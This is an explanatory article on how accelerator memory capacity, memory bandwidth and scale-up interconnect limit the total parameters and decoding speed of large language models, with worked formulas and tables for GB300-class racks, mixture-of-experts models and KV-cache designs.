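# How accelerator memory and interconnect limit the size of frontier AI models

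## Memory, links and compute in AI systems

The size of an AI model is its number of parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts to improve the model's answers. They stay fixed while people use the model. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding agents, stores almost all of its parameters in matrices (tables of numbers) and produces text by multiplying its input by one matrix after another. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion, according to its model card.

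Hardware limits how large AI models can grow. A model's weights have to be stored in fast memory attached to the chips that run it, and the chips have to read that memory many times a second. No single chip has enough of this memory for the largest models, so many chips have to work together over fast links. Training also takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, so the supply of chips is a separate limit. Which limit is reached first depends on quantities that change with every generation of hardware.

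### Parameters, bytes and operations

A computer stores each parameter in a fixed number of bits, which depends on the number format. BF16 takes 16 bits, or two bytes, while FP8 takes one byte and FP4 half a byte. Formats with fewer bits round values more coarsely. Patel and Singh (2026) calculate in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* that GPT-3 fills 350 gigabytes (GB, billions of bytes) at two bytes per parameter. At FP4 it would fill just under 90 GB.

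The chips that run these models are accelerators, which are processors specialised for doing huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. Nvidia's GPUs are the best known, and Google and Amazon design their own. Engineers measure their speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is a single multiplication or addition. "Compute" means this kind of arithmetic, or the capacity to do it. Using fewer bits per number also speeds up the arithmetic. Halving the bits roughly doubles a chip's throughput, according to a rule of thumb in *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research organisation Epoch AI. Common formats have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to shrink them further.

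### Why the memory sits beside the chip

An accelerator is sold as a package containing one or more compute dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM uses the same basic technology as an ordinary computer's working memory, but the manufacturer stacks the chips, commonly 8 or 12 high, and connects them vertically through the silicon.

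A stack of HBM3E, the memory generation in current Nvidia racks, needs more than 1,000 wires to the compute die (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025, *Scaling the Memory Wall*). A circuit board cannot carry wires that dense, so the manufacturer mounts the die and the stacks together on an interposer, a thin base with much finer wiring. Long wires would also add delay and use more energy, so the stacks have to sit right against the edge of the die. Only two of the four edges are free for memory, because the other two carry the connections that leave the package. Designers have little edge to use and cannot add another row of stacks further out, so they stack memory upwards to get enough capacity.

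Two properties of memory matter. Capacity is how many bytes it holds, and bandwidth is how many bytes per second the chip can read from it. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) gives a ballpark comparison of three kinds of memory. One stack of HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), holds 48 GB and delivers 1,638 GB per second. A module of DDR5, ordinary server memory, holds 64 GB but delivers only 51 GB per second, and a flash storage card holds 4,096 GB but delivers only 4 GB per second. Dividing capacity by bandwidth gives the read time, the time it takes to read everything once, which is about 29 milliseconds for the HBM4 stack, 1.3 seconds for the DDR5 module and 17 minutes for the flash card. All three could store a model's weights, but only HBM could supply them dozens of times a second.

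### One rack as an example

NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72 is a liquid-cooled rack with 72 accelerator packages and 36 ordinary processors (CPUs). Each package has 288 GB of HBM, which it can read at 8 terabytes per second (a terabyte, TB, is 1,000 GB). The rack has about 20 TB of HBM in total and can read it at up to 576 TB per second. At that speed, reading all of it once takes 36 milliseconds. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* lists 278 GB per package as usable by software, which also comes to about 20 TB for the rack.

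NVIDIA's specification sheet also lists 37 TB of "fast memory", which includes 17 TB attached to the CPUs. The rack can read the CPU memory at only 14 TB per second, about 40 times more slowly than the HBM, so the relevant capacity for weights that the chips need at every step is the 20 TB of HBM.

The 72 packages form a scale-up domain, a group of accelerators joined by the fastest links available. In this rack the links are NVLink, Nvidia's own interconnect, and switches let every package send to every other at full speed. A scale-out network, built on InfiniBand or Ethernet, joins many racks into a cluster. Finn's *NVLink, NVSwitch, and all that* traces the names to an old argument about whether to add computing capacity by buying a bigger server (scaling up) or more servers (scaling out).

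NVLink is about nine times faster than the scale-out network. Each package has 1.8 TB per second of NVLink bandwidth, but NVIDIA counts both directions in that figure, so a package can send 0.9 TB per second and receive as much. Its connection to the scale-out network runs at 800 gigabits, or 0.1 TB, per second. HBM, at 8 TB per second, is about nine times faster than NVLink. It is therefore best to keep data that a chip needs constantly in its own HBM, and any data it has to fetch from other chips within the same rack.

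### Total and active parameters

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. Each of its layers has an attention block, which combines each token with information from the tokens before it, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately and typically holds about two thirds of the parameters.

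A mixture of experts replaces the single feed-forward block with many smaller ones, called experts. A small trained router scores the experts for each token and sends the token only to the few with the highest scores. Kimi K3 has 896 experts and uses 16 of them for each token, plus two shared experts that process every token. Of its 2.8 trillion parameters, only 104 billion are active, meaning they are used to process a given token. The sparsity ratio, which is total parameters divided by active parameters, is therefore about 27x. This is lower than 896 divided by 16 because every token also uses the attention blocks and the shared experts, which by subtraction contain roughly half of K3's active parameters.

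Most of the largest open models now use this design. Patel and Singh give the sizes for Mixtral, an early example, and NVIDIA gives those for Alibaba's Qwen3.8. The other figures come from Kimi's model card, *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on two models by the Chinese company DeepSeek.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Sparsity ratio |
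|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 46.7 billion | 12.9 billion | 3.6x |
| gpt-oss-120b | 116.8 billion | 5.1 billion | 23x |
| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 32x |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33x |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 25x |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 27x |

The ratios are only roughly comparable, since developers do not all count active parameters in the same way.

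In a mixture-of-experts model such as Qwen3.8, the router may pick any expert for the next token, so all of them have to stay in memory, as Patel and Singh point out. The model therefore needs memory for all 2.4 trillion parameters, although it computes with only the active ones. NVIDIA's statement that Qwen3.8's "serving costs track active parameters" is right for arithmetic but not for memory. Ma and Patterson conclude that a mixture of experts improves quality for a modest increase in training cost, but makes the finished model harder to run because it needs more memory and more communication between chips.

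### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

Serving a trained model to users, also called inference, has two phases. In the first, prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once. The chip reads a block of weights from HBM and applies it to thousands of tokens in parallel, so arithmetic is usually the slow part. Training works similarly but adds a backward pass to compute how to adjust each weight.

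Decode is the phase in which the model produces its answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the one before, so the steps for a single user cannot run in parallel. At every step the chip must read the weights from memory again but uses them only once for that user, so the arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting for data. Operators reduce this waiting by batching, which means computing the next token for many users in the same step so that they share one read of the weights. The roofline model, a standard way of estimating performance, quantifies the trade-off between arithmetic and bandwidth.

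Batching does less for the other thing in HBM, the KV cache. Attention compares each new token with all the earlier ones, and for that purpose it needs two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token in every layer. The system stores them instead of computing them afresh each time. For one conversation the cache takes up

$$2 \times L \times h \times d \times n \times b \ \text{bytes},$$

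where the 2 stands for key and value, $L$ is the number of layers, $h$ the number of key-value heads (parallel copies of the attention computation that keep their own keys and values), $d$ the length of each list, $n$ the number of tokens so far and $b$ the bytes per number. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and 8 such heads with lists of 128 numbers. At two bytes per number, a conversation of 4,096 tokens takes 1.3 GB and one of 131,072 tokens takes 43 GB, against 140 GB for the weights. Every user needs a separate cache, while all users share one copy of the weights. A handful of very long conversations can therefore fill more memory than the model itself.

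Developers have found ways to shrink the cache. At a context of one million tokens, for example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs about a tenth as much cache as the company's previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2. But even a smaller cache takes up HBM that could otherwise hold weights, and the chip has to read both.

### Splitting a model over many chips

There are three common ways to divide one model among accelerators, and large systems combine them.

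Tensor parallelism splits each matrix in a layer across several chips. Each chip multiplies its slice, then exchanges partial results with the others before any of them can continue. This happens in every layer, so the chips communicate frequently.

With expert parallelism, each chip holds some of the experts. After the router chooses experts for a token, the token's data goes to the chips that hold them, and the results come back. Kimi K3 has 92 layers with experts, so each token can make this round trip 92 times. The router's choice differs from token to token, so any chip may have to send data to any other.

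Pipeline parallelism divides the model by depth. One group of chips holds the first layers, the next group holds the following ones, and a token passes through the groups in turn. Only the hand-over between groups uses the network. In a conventional model that represents each token as 7,000 two-byte numbers, the hand-over is about 14 kilobytes per token. However, a longer pipeline does not speed up any one user's answer, because the next token cannot start until the previous one has passed through the last group.

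*Leveraging high-speed, rack-scale GPU interconnect with NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*, an article by the cloud provider Nebius, describes a training run that combines these methods. The run trains a model of 340 billion parameters on 128 GPUs. Tensor parallelism splits each layer 8 ways and the pipeline has 4 stages, so one copy of the model takes up 32 GPUs. Four copies work on different data at the same time. This data parallelism speeds up training but does not help a model fit in memory.

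Tensor and expert parallelism communicate constantly, so they gain most from staying inside the scale-up domain, according to SemiAnalysis' *scale up vs scale out*. NVIDIA makes the same argument for the 72-package rack it sells. Moonshot's advice carries more weight because it doesn't sell racks. Kimi (2026) recommends running K3 on systems that link 64 or more accelerators, because inference is more efficient in larger high-bandwidth domains. The data passed between pipeline stages is small enough to cross the slower network, so an operator can chain several domains, each holding some of the layers.

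### Three ceilings on model size

HBM capacity limits a model's total parameters because the weights may not fit. The limit depends on how much HBM a scale-up domain has, how many bytes each parameter takes and how much space the KV cache needs. Kimi K3, today's largest open model, is far below this limit. At FP4, its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 TB, about 7% of the HBM in one GB300 rack.

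Weights that fit in memory may still take too long to read. A rack with full memory would need 36 milliseconds to read all of it once, and decoding has to read weights at every step. This delays each token, both for a person waiting for an answer and for an agent that has to produce tens of thousands of tokens to finish a task.

A developer may also have too little compute to train a model that large. The compute needed depends on the number of active parameters and the amount of training text. Patel and Singh estimate that Meta used about 7 × 10²³ operations to train the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and about 6 × 10²⁴ to train the 70-billion version, nearly nine times as many for the same 15 trillion tokens. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer who makes the model bigger has to train it on less text, and past some size the result is a worse model, even if there is enough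 memory to hold it.

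## How many parameters fit in memory

### The capacity formula

Four quantities determine the largest model that a group of accelerators can hold in HBM:

$$P_{\max} = \frac{N \times H \times f}{b}$$

The maximum number of total parameters is $P_{\max} = NHf/b$, where $N$ is the number of scale-up domains that share the model, $H$ is the HBM per domain in bytes, $f$ is the fraction of that HBM that holds weights, and $b$ is the bytes per parameter. Most of the remaining memory goes to the KV cache. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (Nesov, 2026) uses this formula with $f$ set to one half and treats the result as an upper bound.

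Software can use about 20 TB of HBM in a GB300 rack. If weights take up half of that, the rack can hold 20 trillion parameters in FP4, 10 trillion in FP8 or 5 trillion in BF16. Two racks in a pipeline would hold twice as many, though each answer would take longer. The FP4 figure assumes that a model keeps its quality at four bits.

The number format affects which machines can run a model. Z.ai's GLM 5.3 comes in FP8 and BF16 versions, and the BF16 weights take about 1.51 TB. SGLang's *GLM 5.3*, a guide to running the model with this serving software, warns that a server with eight AMD MI300X accelerators and 1.5 TB of HBM cannot hold these weights plus a KV cache. The FP8 version is half the size and runs on the same server.

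The formula counts every weight once, but real systems keep extra copies of some. Each expert can sit on a single package, but a system may keep a copy of the attention blocks and shared experts on every package to avoid communication. Jason (2026), in *Small by Design or by Default*, a pseudonymous blog post, builds this into the formula:

$$P_{\max} = \frac{M}{d + (1-d)/n}$$

where $M$ is the number of parameters that fit on one package, $n$ the number of packages and $d$ the share of parameters outside the experts. With $d$ at 5%, a GB300 rack completely full of FP8 weights would hold 4.6 trillion parameters. Without copies it would hold 20.7 trillion.

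This correction is too large. Jason sets $d$ equal to the share of active parameters, but these include the experts that the router has chosen. In Kimi K3, the attention blocks and shared experts hold only about 2% of all parameters. Copying them to every package would make the model take up 2.3 times as much memory and lower the FP4 ceiling from 20 trillion to about 9 trillion parameters. Tensor parallelism reduces the extra memory further, because several packages can split one copy. If each group of eight packages shares a copy, the rack holds nine copies and the model takes up only about 15% more memory than the formula assumes.

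### Cache per token

Dividing the earlier cache formula by the number of tokens gives the cache per token, $2 \times L \times h \times d \times b$ bytes, where $d$ is the length of each key or value list. For Llama 3 70B, this is 327,680 bytes. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) calculates that a conversation of one million tokens takes up 328 GB at that rate. This is more than the HBM in a GB300 package.

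The attention design determines how much each layer stores. Llama uses grouped-query attention, in which each group of eight heads shares one set of keys and values. *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) gives the resulting cache size as 4,096 bytes per token per layer. In the original design, multi-head attention, each of Llama's 64 heads would keep its own keys and values, and the cache would be eight times larger.

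DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, uses multi-head latent attention, which compresses the keys and values of all heads into one short list and stores only that. The list takes 1,152 bytes per token in each layer (576 two-byte numbers), or 70,272 bytes per token across the model's 61 layers. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports a matching figure for the model and lists 516 KB per token for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model with grouped-query attention.

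A session of 100,000 tokens therefore takes 7 GB with DeepSeek-V3's cache. The 10 TB in the other half of the rack's memory holds about 1,400 such sessions, or roughly 20 per package. With Llama 3.1 405B's cache, the same space holds about 190 sessions.

Sessions of this length are realistic for agents. *GLM 5.3 Optimizations, Part 1* (2026), a post by the developers of vLLM, another serving program, uses a test workload that starts with a prompt of 74,160 tokens and reaches about 86,000 after 13 turns. According to Zhao and Liu (2026), in *Heterogeneous Computing*, a coding agent's context can grow to 300,000 tokens and in some cases beyond a million.

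The count of 1,400 assumes that the rack stores each session once. When tensor parallelism splits a layer with latent attention, however, every chip in the group needs the same compressed list, according to vLLM. Groups of eight packages would then hold eight copies of each cache, and the rack would have room for only about 180 sessions. An operator can avoid this by putting whole attention blocks on every package and giving each package its own users, but the rack would then again hold 72 copies of the attention weights.

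### Weights, context length and users

Weights and caches share the same memory, so a model fits on $N$ domains only if

$$P \times b + u \times s \times c \le N \times H$$

where $P$ is the number of total parameters, $u$ the number of users served at once, $s$ the tokens in each session and $c$ the cache bytes per token. An operator can exchange any of these for another. In FP4, another trillion parameters takes 0.5 TB, which is the space of about 70 sessions of 100,000 tokens with DeepSeek-V3's cache. Sessions ten times as long leave room for a tenth as many users. For one GB300 rack, with no duplicates, the options look like this:

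| Share of HBM for weights | Parameters in FP4 | Sessions of 100,000 tokens | Sessions of 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10 trillion | 2,100 | 210 |
| 50% | 20 trillion | 1,400 | 140 |
| 75% | 30 trillion | 710 | 71 |
| 90% | 36 trillion | 280 | 28 |

The table is too favorable to large models because it assumes they all have the same cache per token as DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active. Nesov expects the cache per token to grow with the square root of active parameters, or more slowly. A model with 20 trillion total parameters and a sparsity ratio of 30x would have about 670 billion active parameters, 18 times as many as DeepSeek-V3, so its cache per token could be up to about four times as large. At that upper limit, half a rack would hold about 340 sessions of 100,000 tokens instead of 1,400.

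### Compressed and sparse attention

Newer attention designs shrink the cache much further. DeepSeek-V4 merges the cache entries of neighbouring tokens, storing one entry for every 4 tokens in about half of its layers and one for every 128 in most of the others. Each layer also keeps uncompressed entries for the latest 128 tokens, which take a small, fixed amount of memory.

*DeepSeek-V4* puts the cache at about 2% of what a common grouped-query design would need at one million tokens. That baseline takes 4,096 bytes per token per layer, or 250 KB per token for the 61 layers of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the model needs about 5 KB per token. The layer settings of the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash imply about 3.5 KB. V4-Pro has 3.8 times as many active parameters as V4-Flash but only about 1.4 times as much cache, because both store entries of the same length and V4-Pro just has more layers. The square-root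 rule would predict 1.9 times, so Nesov was right to allow for slower growth.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 552 billion parameters in its main network and reports a cache of only 890 bytes per token, which follows from its settings. Of the model's 40 layers, 38 attend to the whole context, but only four of them store a cache for it, and the others reuse those caches. Each cache entry has 512 numbers in FP4 and another 128 that the model uses to search the cache, for a total of 356 bytes including FP4's scaling factors. Three of the four layers store one entry for every two tokens and the fourth stores one for every token, which makes 3 × 178 + 356 = 890 bytes per token.

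| Model | Cache per token | One session of 100,000 tokens | Sessions in 10 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 516 KB | 52 GB | 190 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70 KB | 7 GB | 1,400 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | about 5 KB | 0.5 GB | 20,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.89 KB | 0.09 GB | 110,000 |

DeepSeek found only a marginal loss of quality from storing the cache in FP4. Before the final stages of training, V4.1-Flash performed about as well as V4-Pro, with a third of the total parameters. DeepSeek also improved the training data, so that comparison does not isolate the effect of the smaller cache.

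Developers can also shrink the cache of an existing model. *XQUANT* (Tomar, Hooper and colleagues, 2025) stores each layer's input, which is one list of numbers per token, instead of separate keys and values, and recomputes the keys and values when the model needs them. Successive layers have similar inputs, so one version of the method stores only the differences between them, in two or three bits per number. On Llama-2-7B, this version cut the cache tenfold and raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by only 0.01. A 12.5-fold cut raised it by 0.1. Models with grouped-query attention already store less, and their cache shrank 6.7-fold for a similar loss. Recomputing the keys and values takes additional arithmetic at every step.

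With sparse attention, the model picks out a limited number of relevant cache entries for each new token, such as 512, and reads only those. This saves arithmetic and bandwidth but doesn't by itself save memory, because the next token may need entries that this one skipped. LMSYS's *HiSparse* (2026) explains that the whole cache therefore normally has to stay in HBM. *ESS* (2025), by engineers at Baidu, reports that the cache of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which uses sparse attention without merging tokens, still grows in proportion to the context. GPU memory therefore limits how many users fit in a batch, which in turn limits decoding speed.

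GLM 5.3 has the same structure, and vLLM's developers ran into this problem on a server with eight Nvidia H200 accelerators. The FP8 weights fill about two thirds of the server's 1.1 TB of HBM. The model could not use its full context of one million tokens until they moved the unselected cache entries to the CPU's memory.

### Whether half is a reasonable share

The case for giving half of the memory to weights rests on the cost of decoding. Since a batch shares one read of the weights, the chips read $P \times b / u + s \times c$ bytes for each output token. If the memory is full, this simplifies to

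$$\frac{s \times c}{1 - f}$$

When weights fill half of the HBM, generating each output token requires reading twice as many bytes as the user's own cache holds. The multiple rises to four when weights fill 75% and to ten when they fill 90%. Reducing the share from 50% to 25% cuts the bytes read per token by only a third. Larger models therefore become expensive to serve once their weights take up more than about half of the HBM, at least when the model reads the whole cache at every step.

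Compressed attention weakens this argument. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the cache for 1,400 sessions of 100,000 tokens takes up 0.13 TB, less than 1% of a GB300 rack's HBM. Even if a much larger model needed several times more cache per token, an operator could give over 90% of the HBM to weights and serve as many users as in the DeepSeek-V3 example. This would raise the ceiling from 20 trillion parameters to between 36 and 40 trillion in FP4. The ceiling cannot exceed 40 trillion because the weights alone would then fill the HBM.

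The share of memory used for weights varies widely in practice. *FengHuang* (2025) describes large serving systems that minimise the memory for weights and reserve most of the total for the cache, which suggests a share well below half, like the 7% of a GB300 rack that Kimi K3 would fill. On smaller servers, weights often take more than half. For example, the BF16 version of GLM 5.3 fills about three quarters of the 2 TB on a server with eight AMD MI325X accelerators, a configuration that SGLang supports. Jason recommends reserving 40 to 50% for the cache and working data, although his published ceilings correspond to a reserve of only 30%.

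Assuming that parameters fill half of memory is fair for estimating a ceiling, but it poorly describes how operators run today's open models on a large rack. This share also affects the ceiling less than the number format does. Raising the share from 30% to 90% triples the FP4 ceiling, from 12 to 36 trillion parameters, while moving from BF16 to FP4 quadruples the ceiling.

### Capacity and the roofline model

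In the roofline model, a chip's speed is at most the smaller of its peak arithmetic rate and its memory bandwidth multiplied by the operational intensity. Operational intensity is the number of operations the chip performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. In January 2026, Zhao and Liu added a second measure, the capacity footprint, which is the number of bytes each request needs in memory.

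Operational intensity is the number of operations a chip performs per byte it moves. Multiplying a weight matrix of $m$ by $d$ numbers by the data for $L$ tokens takes $2mdL$ operations and moves $md + dL + mL$ numbers. If $m$ and $d$ are both 4,096 and each number takes one byte, the operational intensity is about 2 for a single token, as in decode, and about 2,700 for 4,096 tokens, as in prefill. A request's capacity footprint is its share of the weights, $md$ divided by the number of requests in the batch, plus its own cache.

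The memory needed per user falls as the batch grows, but not below the size of each user's cache. With sessions of 100,000 tokens, DeepSeek-V3 in FP8 needs 678 GB for a single user, 49 GB per user in a batch of 16, and 7.5 GB per user in a batch of 1,400.

In the roofline model, a chip that falls short of its peak arithmetic rate must be using all of its bandwidth. Zhao and Liu point out that a system generating tokens often uses neither fully. They attribute this to memory capacity, which the roofline model leaves out. A few long sessions can fill the HBM, leaving no room for the additional users who would keep the chip busy.

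Buying more accelerators is an expensive way to solve the problem. Llama 3 70B takes 140 GB in BF16 and one coding session of 300,000 tokens adds 98 GB, which together exceed the 192 GB on an Nvidia B200. A second B200 provides enough memory, but it also adds arithmetic and bandwidth that a single session cannot fully use, and the operational intensity stays as low as before.

Zhao and Liu calculate footprints from typical prompt and answer lengths for four kinds of agent and report no measurements of idle hardware. Their main example is a dense model with a large cache, which makes capacity look scarcer than it would be for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. But the mechanism applies to any model whose weights and caches fill the memory before the batch is large enough. Zhao and Liu conclude that operators should run prefill and decode on separate accelerators, each with its own balance of arithmetic,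 bandwidth and capacity.

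## How memory read time limits the size of a served model

Both memory capacity and read time limit the size of a served model. A larger model takes longer to read at every decoding step, so the maximum size depends on the required decoding speed. With GB300 racks and FP4 weights, the maximum is about 20 trillion parameters at 80 tokens per second and about 140 trillion at 20 tokens per second.

### The ridge point

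In the roofline model, the arithmetic and bandwidth limits meet at the ridge point, which is the peak arithmetic rate divided by the memory bandwidth. Nvidia's H100, from the generation before the GB200 and GB300, performs about 10¹⁵ BF16 operations per second and reads 3.3 TB per second, so its ridge point is about 300 operations per byte. A task that performs fewer operations per byte read leaves arithmetic units idle, and one that performs more leaves bandwidth unused.

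Decoding for a single user is far below the ridge point. For each parameter, the chip reads two bytes in BF16 and performs two operations, a multiplication and an addition, which is one operation per byte. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* gives the H100's ridge point as 295 operations per byte, so one user can use only about 0.3% of the chip's arithmetic capacity, however good the software.

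### Batching helps with weights but not with caches

With 100 users in a batch, the chip does 100 times as much arithmetic per read of the weights. A dense BF16 model therefore reaches the H100's ridge point at about 295 users. Lower precision hardly changes this number, because halving the bits doubles the operations per byte and also roughly doubles the chip's peak rate.

A mixture of experts needs a larger batch, since the chips read all the weights but use only a few of them for each token. Reiner Pope, who runs the chip startup MatX and used to work on Google's accelerators, calculates in an April 2026 blackboard lecture, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Reiner Pope*, that the batch has to be about 300 times the sparsity ratio. He uses a ratio of 8 for DeepSeek-V3, taking 32 of its 256 experts to be active, and arrives at 2,000 to 3,000 users. But the model activates only 8 experts, and its parameter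 counts give a ratio of 18, so the batch should be closer to 5,400. Kimi K3, with a ratio of 27, would need about 8,100. Both batches are well above the 1,400 sessions of 100,000 tokens that fit in half of a GB300 rack with DeepSeek-V3's cache.

Cache reads don't benefit from batching, because doubling the batch doubles both the arithmetic for attention and the bytes that the chip reads for it. In the original attention design, the chip does one operation per byte in BF16 at any batch size. *HiKV* (2026) shows that for Llama 3 8B with long contexts, the cache accounts for about 20% of memory traffic with one user and over 90% with 64 users.

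Grouped-query attention raises the intensity because the chip uses each cached number once per head in the group. Llama 3 70B's groups of eight give 8 operations per byte, still only about 3% of the H100's ridge point. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) estimates that removing the bottleneck would take groups of about 100 heads. The paper also calculates the cost of these reads for Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters and 360 KB of cache per token. With a context of 100,000 tokens, each output token requires reading 36 GB of cache, which alone costs $6.06 per million output tokens at $2 per hour for an H100.

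Latent attention does more arithmetic for each byte read from memory, because all 128 of DeepSeek-V3's heads work from the same compressed list. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, calculate that its attention approaches 512 operations per byte in FP8 as the context grows, against 32 for Llama 3.1 405B. The chip they model has a ridge point of about 560. Patel and Singh therefore overstate the case when they place decode attention far below the ridge point on essentially all current accelerators. Their claim holds for Llama's design, but DeepSeek's comes close to the ridge point because it does more arithmetic in exchange for a smaller cache.

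### Several tokens from one read

Speculative decoding reduces the number of memory reads per token. A small, fast draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, because it can process in parallel any tokens it already has. The system accepts each guess with probability $\min(1, p/q)$, where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that the large model and the draft model give the token. At the first rejection, it discards the remaining guesses and draws a replacement from a corrected distribution. The output has exactly the same probability distribution as if the large model had generated every token itself.

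If the large model accepts each guess with probability $\alpha$ and the draft model makes $\gamma$ guesses, a pass yields on average

$$\frac{1-\alpha^{\gamma}}{1-\alpha}$$

tokens. Erdil measured acceptance rates of 0.7 to 0.9 for pairs of Llama models. With a rate of 0.8 and four guesses, a pass yields 2.95 tokens. The gain in speed is smaller, because the draft model also takes time. In Erdil's calculations, speculative decoding with a separate draft model speeds up Llama 3 70B by about a third at a similar cost per token, and Llama 3.1 405B about twofold. In a related technique, multi-token prediction, extra layers in the large model make the guesses.

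### Deriving the bound

Vladimir Nesov uses read times to put an upper bound on model size. Suppose a model is spread over a pipeline of $N$ scale-up domains, with weights filling half of the HBM and caches the other half. Let $s$ be the read time of a package (in the capacity formulas, $s$ was the session length). All packages in a domain read in parallel, so $s$ is also the domain's read time.

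Reading the weights takes $s/2$ in each domain. A token passes through the $N$ domains one after another, so it waits $Ns/2$ in total for weight reads.

The caches take less time. To keep every domain busy, the operator runs $N$ groups of users at once, each at a different stage of the pipeline. A domain stores the caches of all $N$ groups for its own layers, but only reads those of the group it is currently processing. This takes $s/(2N)$ per domain, or $s/2$ over the whole pipeline. A complete pass therefore takes

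$$T = \frac{Ns}{2} + \frac{s}{2} = \frac{(N+1)\,s}{2}.$$

If speculative decoding yields $k$ tokens per pass, each user receives $k/T$ tokens per second. For this to be at least $v$, the number of domains can be at most

$$N \le \frac{2k}{vs} - 1.$$

Nesov assumes a target of 80 tokens per second and $k = 3$, which leaves 37.5 ms for each pass. A GB200 rack takes 24 ms to read all its memory. Two of these racks need 24 ms for the weights and 12 ms for the caches, which just fits, while three would need 48 ms. GB300 racks have the same bandwidth but 50% more memory, so their read time is 36 ms and only one rack fits. Nvidia's Rubin packages have as much HBM as the GB300 but read all of it in 13 ms, which allows four racks.

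The table applies the formula to both speeds. An H100 server, which links only eight packages, is included for comparison.

| Domain | HBM | Read time | Domains at 80 tokens/s | FP4 ceiling | Domains at 20 tokens/s | FP4 ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 0.64 TB | 24 ms | 2 | 1.3 trillion | 11 | 7 trillion |
| GB200 rack | 14 TB | 24 ms | 2 | 28 trillion | 11 | 150 trillion |
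| GB300 rack | 20 TB | 36 ms | 1 | 20 trillion | 7 | 140 trillion |
| Rubin rack | 20 TB | 13 ms | 4 | 80 trillion | 22 | 440 trillion |

At 80 tokens per second, the GB300 has a lower ceiling than the older GB200, even though it has more memory. Extra capacity without extra bandwidth lengthens the read time. The difference is partly due to rounding, because the formula only allows whole racks.

The results are sensitive to $k$. If speculative decoding only doubles the speed, the bound falls to one GB200 rack or two Rubin racks. A single GB300 rack with its memory full would reach 56 tokens per second, so an operator who needs 80 would have to leave part of the HBM empty.

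### The ceiling depends on the speed demanded

At 20 tokens per second, a pass can take up to 150 ms. Seven GB300 racks take 144 ms per pass and, with weights in half of their memory, hold 140 trillion parameters in FP4, 50 times as many as Kimi K3.

Whether 20 tokens per second is enough depends on the use. Epoch AI notes that people's reading speed used to be the benchmark, but it became obsolete once models began to work in long agentic loops. An agent that has to write 50,000 tokens one after another needs about 10 minutes at 80 tokens per second and 42 minutes at 20. The slower speed may be acceptable for overnight research or bulk processing.

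The larger model is also more expensive to run because it uses more rack time per token. In a pipeline of $N$ racks, each rack spends $(s/2)(1 + 1/N)$ on a group of users, and all $N$ racks have to work on the group before it gets its next tokens. If the groups are equally large, the rack time per token is $(N+1)/2$ times that of a single rack, or four times for seven racks. This is an underestimate if the larger model also has a larger cache, because fewer users then fit in each group.

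Operators can also serve a given model faster at a higher cost. Pope attributes the "fast modes" of some coding assistants, which cost six times as much and deliver tokens 2.5 times faster, mainly to smaller batches. A smaller batch shortens each step but splits the cost of reading the weights among fewer users. Speed is limited because even a batch of one has to wait for the weights to be read. Larger batches save less and less, since each user still needs their own arithmetic and cache reads.

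### Why the size of the domain matters

In the interview, the host, Dwarkesh Patel, suggests that model sizes barely grew for some years after GPT-4 because operators were waiting for racks with enough memory. Pope disagrees. An operator can always add racks to a pipeline to hold more weights, so one rack's capacity should not limit model size. What a larger domain adds is bandwidth. The time to read the weights is

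$$\frac{P \times b}{D \times B},$$

where $P$ is the number of total parameters, $b$ the bytes per parameter, $D$ the number of packages in a domain and $B$ the bandwidth of each package. The number of racks in the pipeline does not appear, because a token visits them in turn and only one domain at a time reads on its behalf. Pope estimates that $B$ grows 1.5-fold to twofold per generation, whereas $D$ rose from 8 to 72 in a single step between the H100 and the GB200.

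For example, a GB300 rack can read Kimi K3's 1.4 TB of FP4 weights in 2.4 ms. A pipeline of five H100 servers could also hold the model, but each server reads only 26 TB per second, so reading the weights would take 53 ms in total. With $k = 3$, this limits each user to less than 57 tokens per second, before counting the time to read any caches. Similarly, H100 servers and GB200 racks have equal read times in the table, but the ceiling for the racks is about 20 times higher.

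Pipelining between racks uses little network bandwidth. Pope compares how long the fast links inside a rack and the slow network between racks are busy by multiplying the number of active experts by the layers per rack and by two, because data travels to the experts and back, then dividing by eight, the approximate ratio of their speeds. If Kimi K3's 92 expert layers were divided among four racks, the fast links would be busy about 90 times as long as the slow network.

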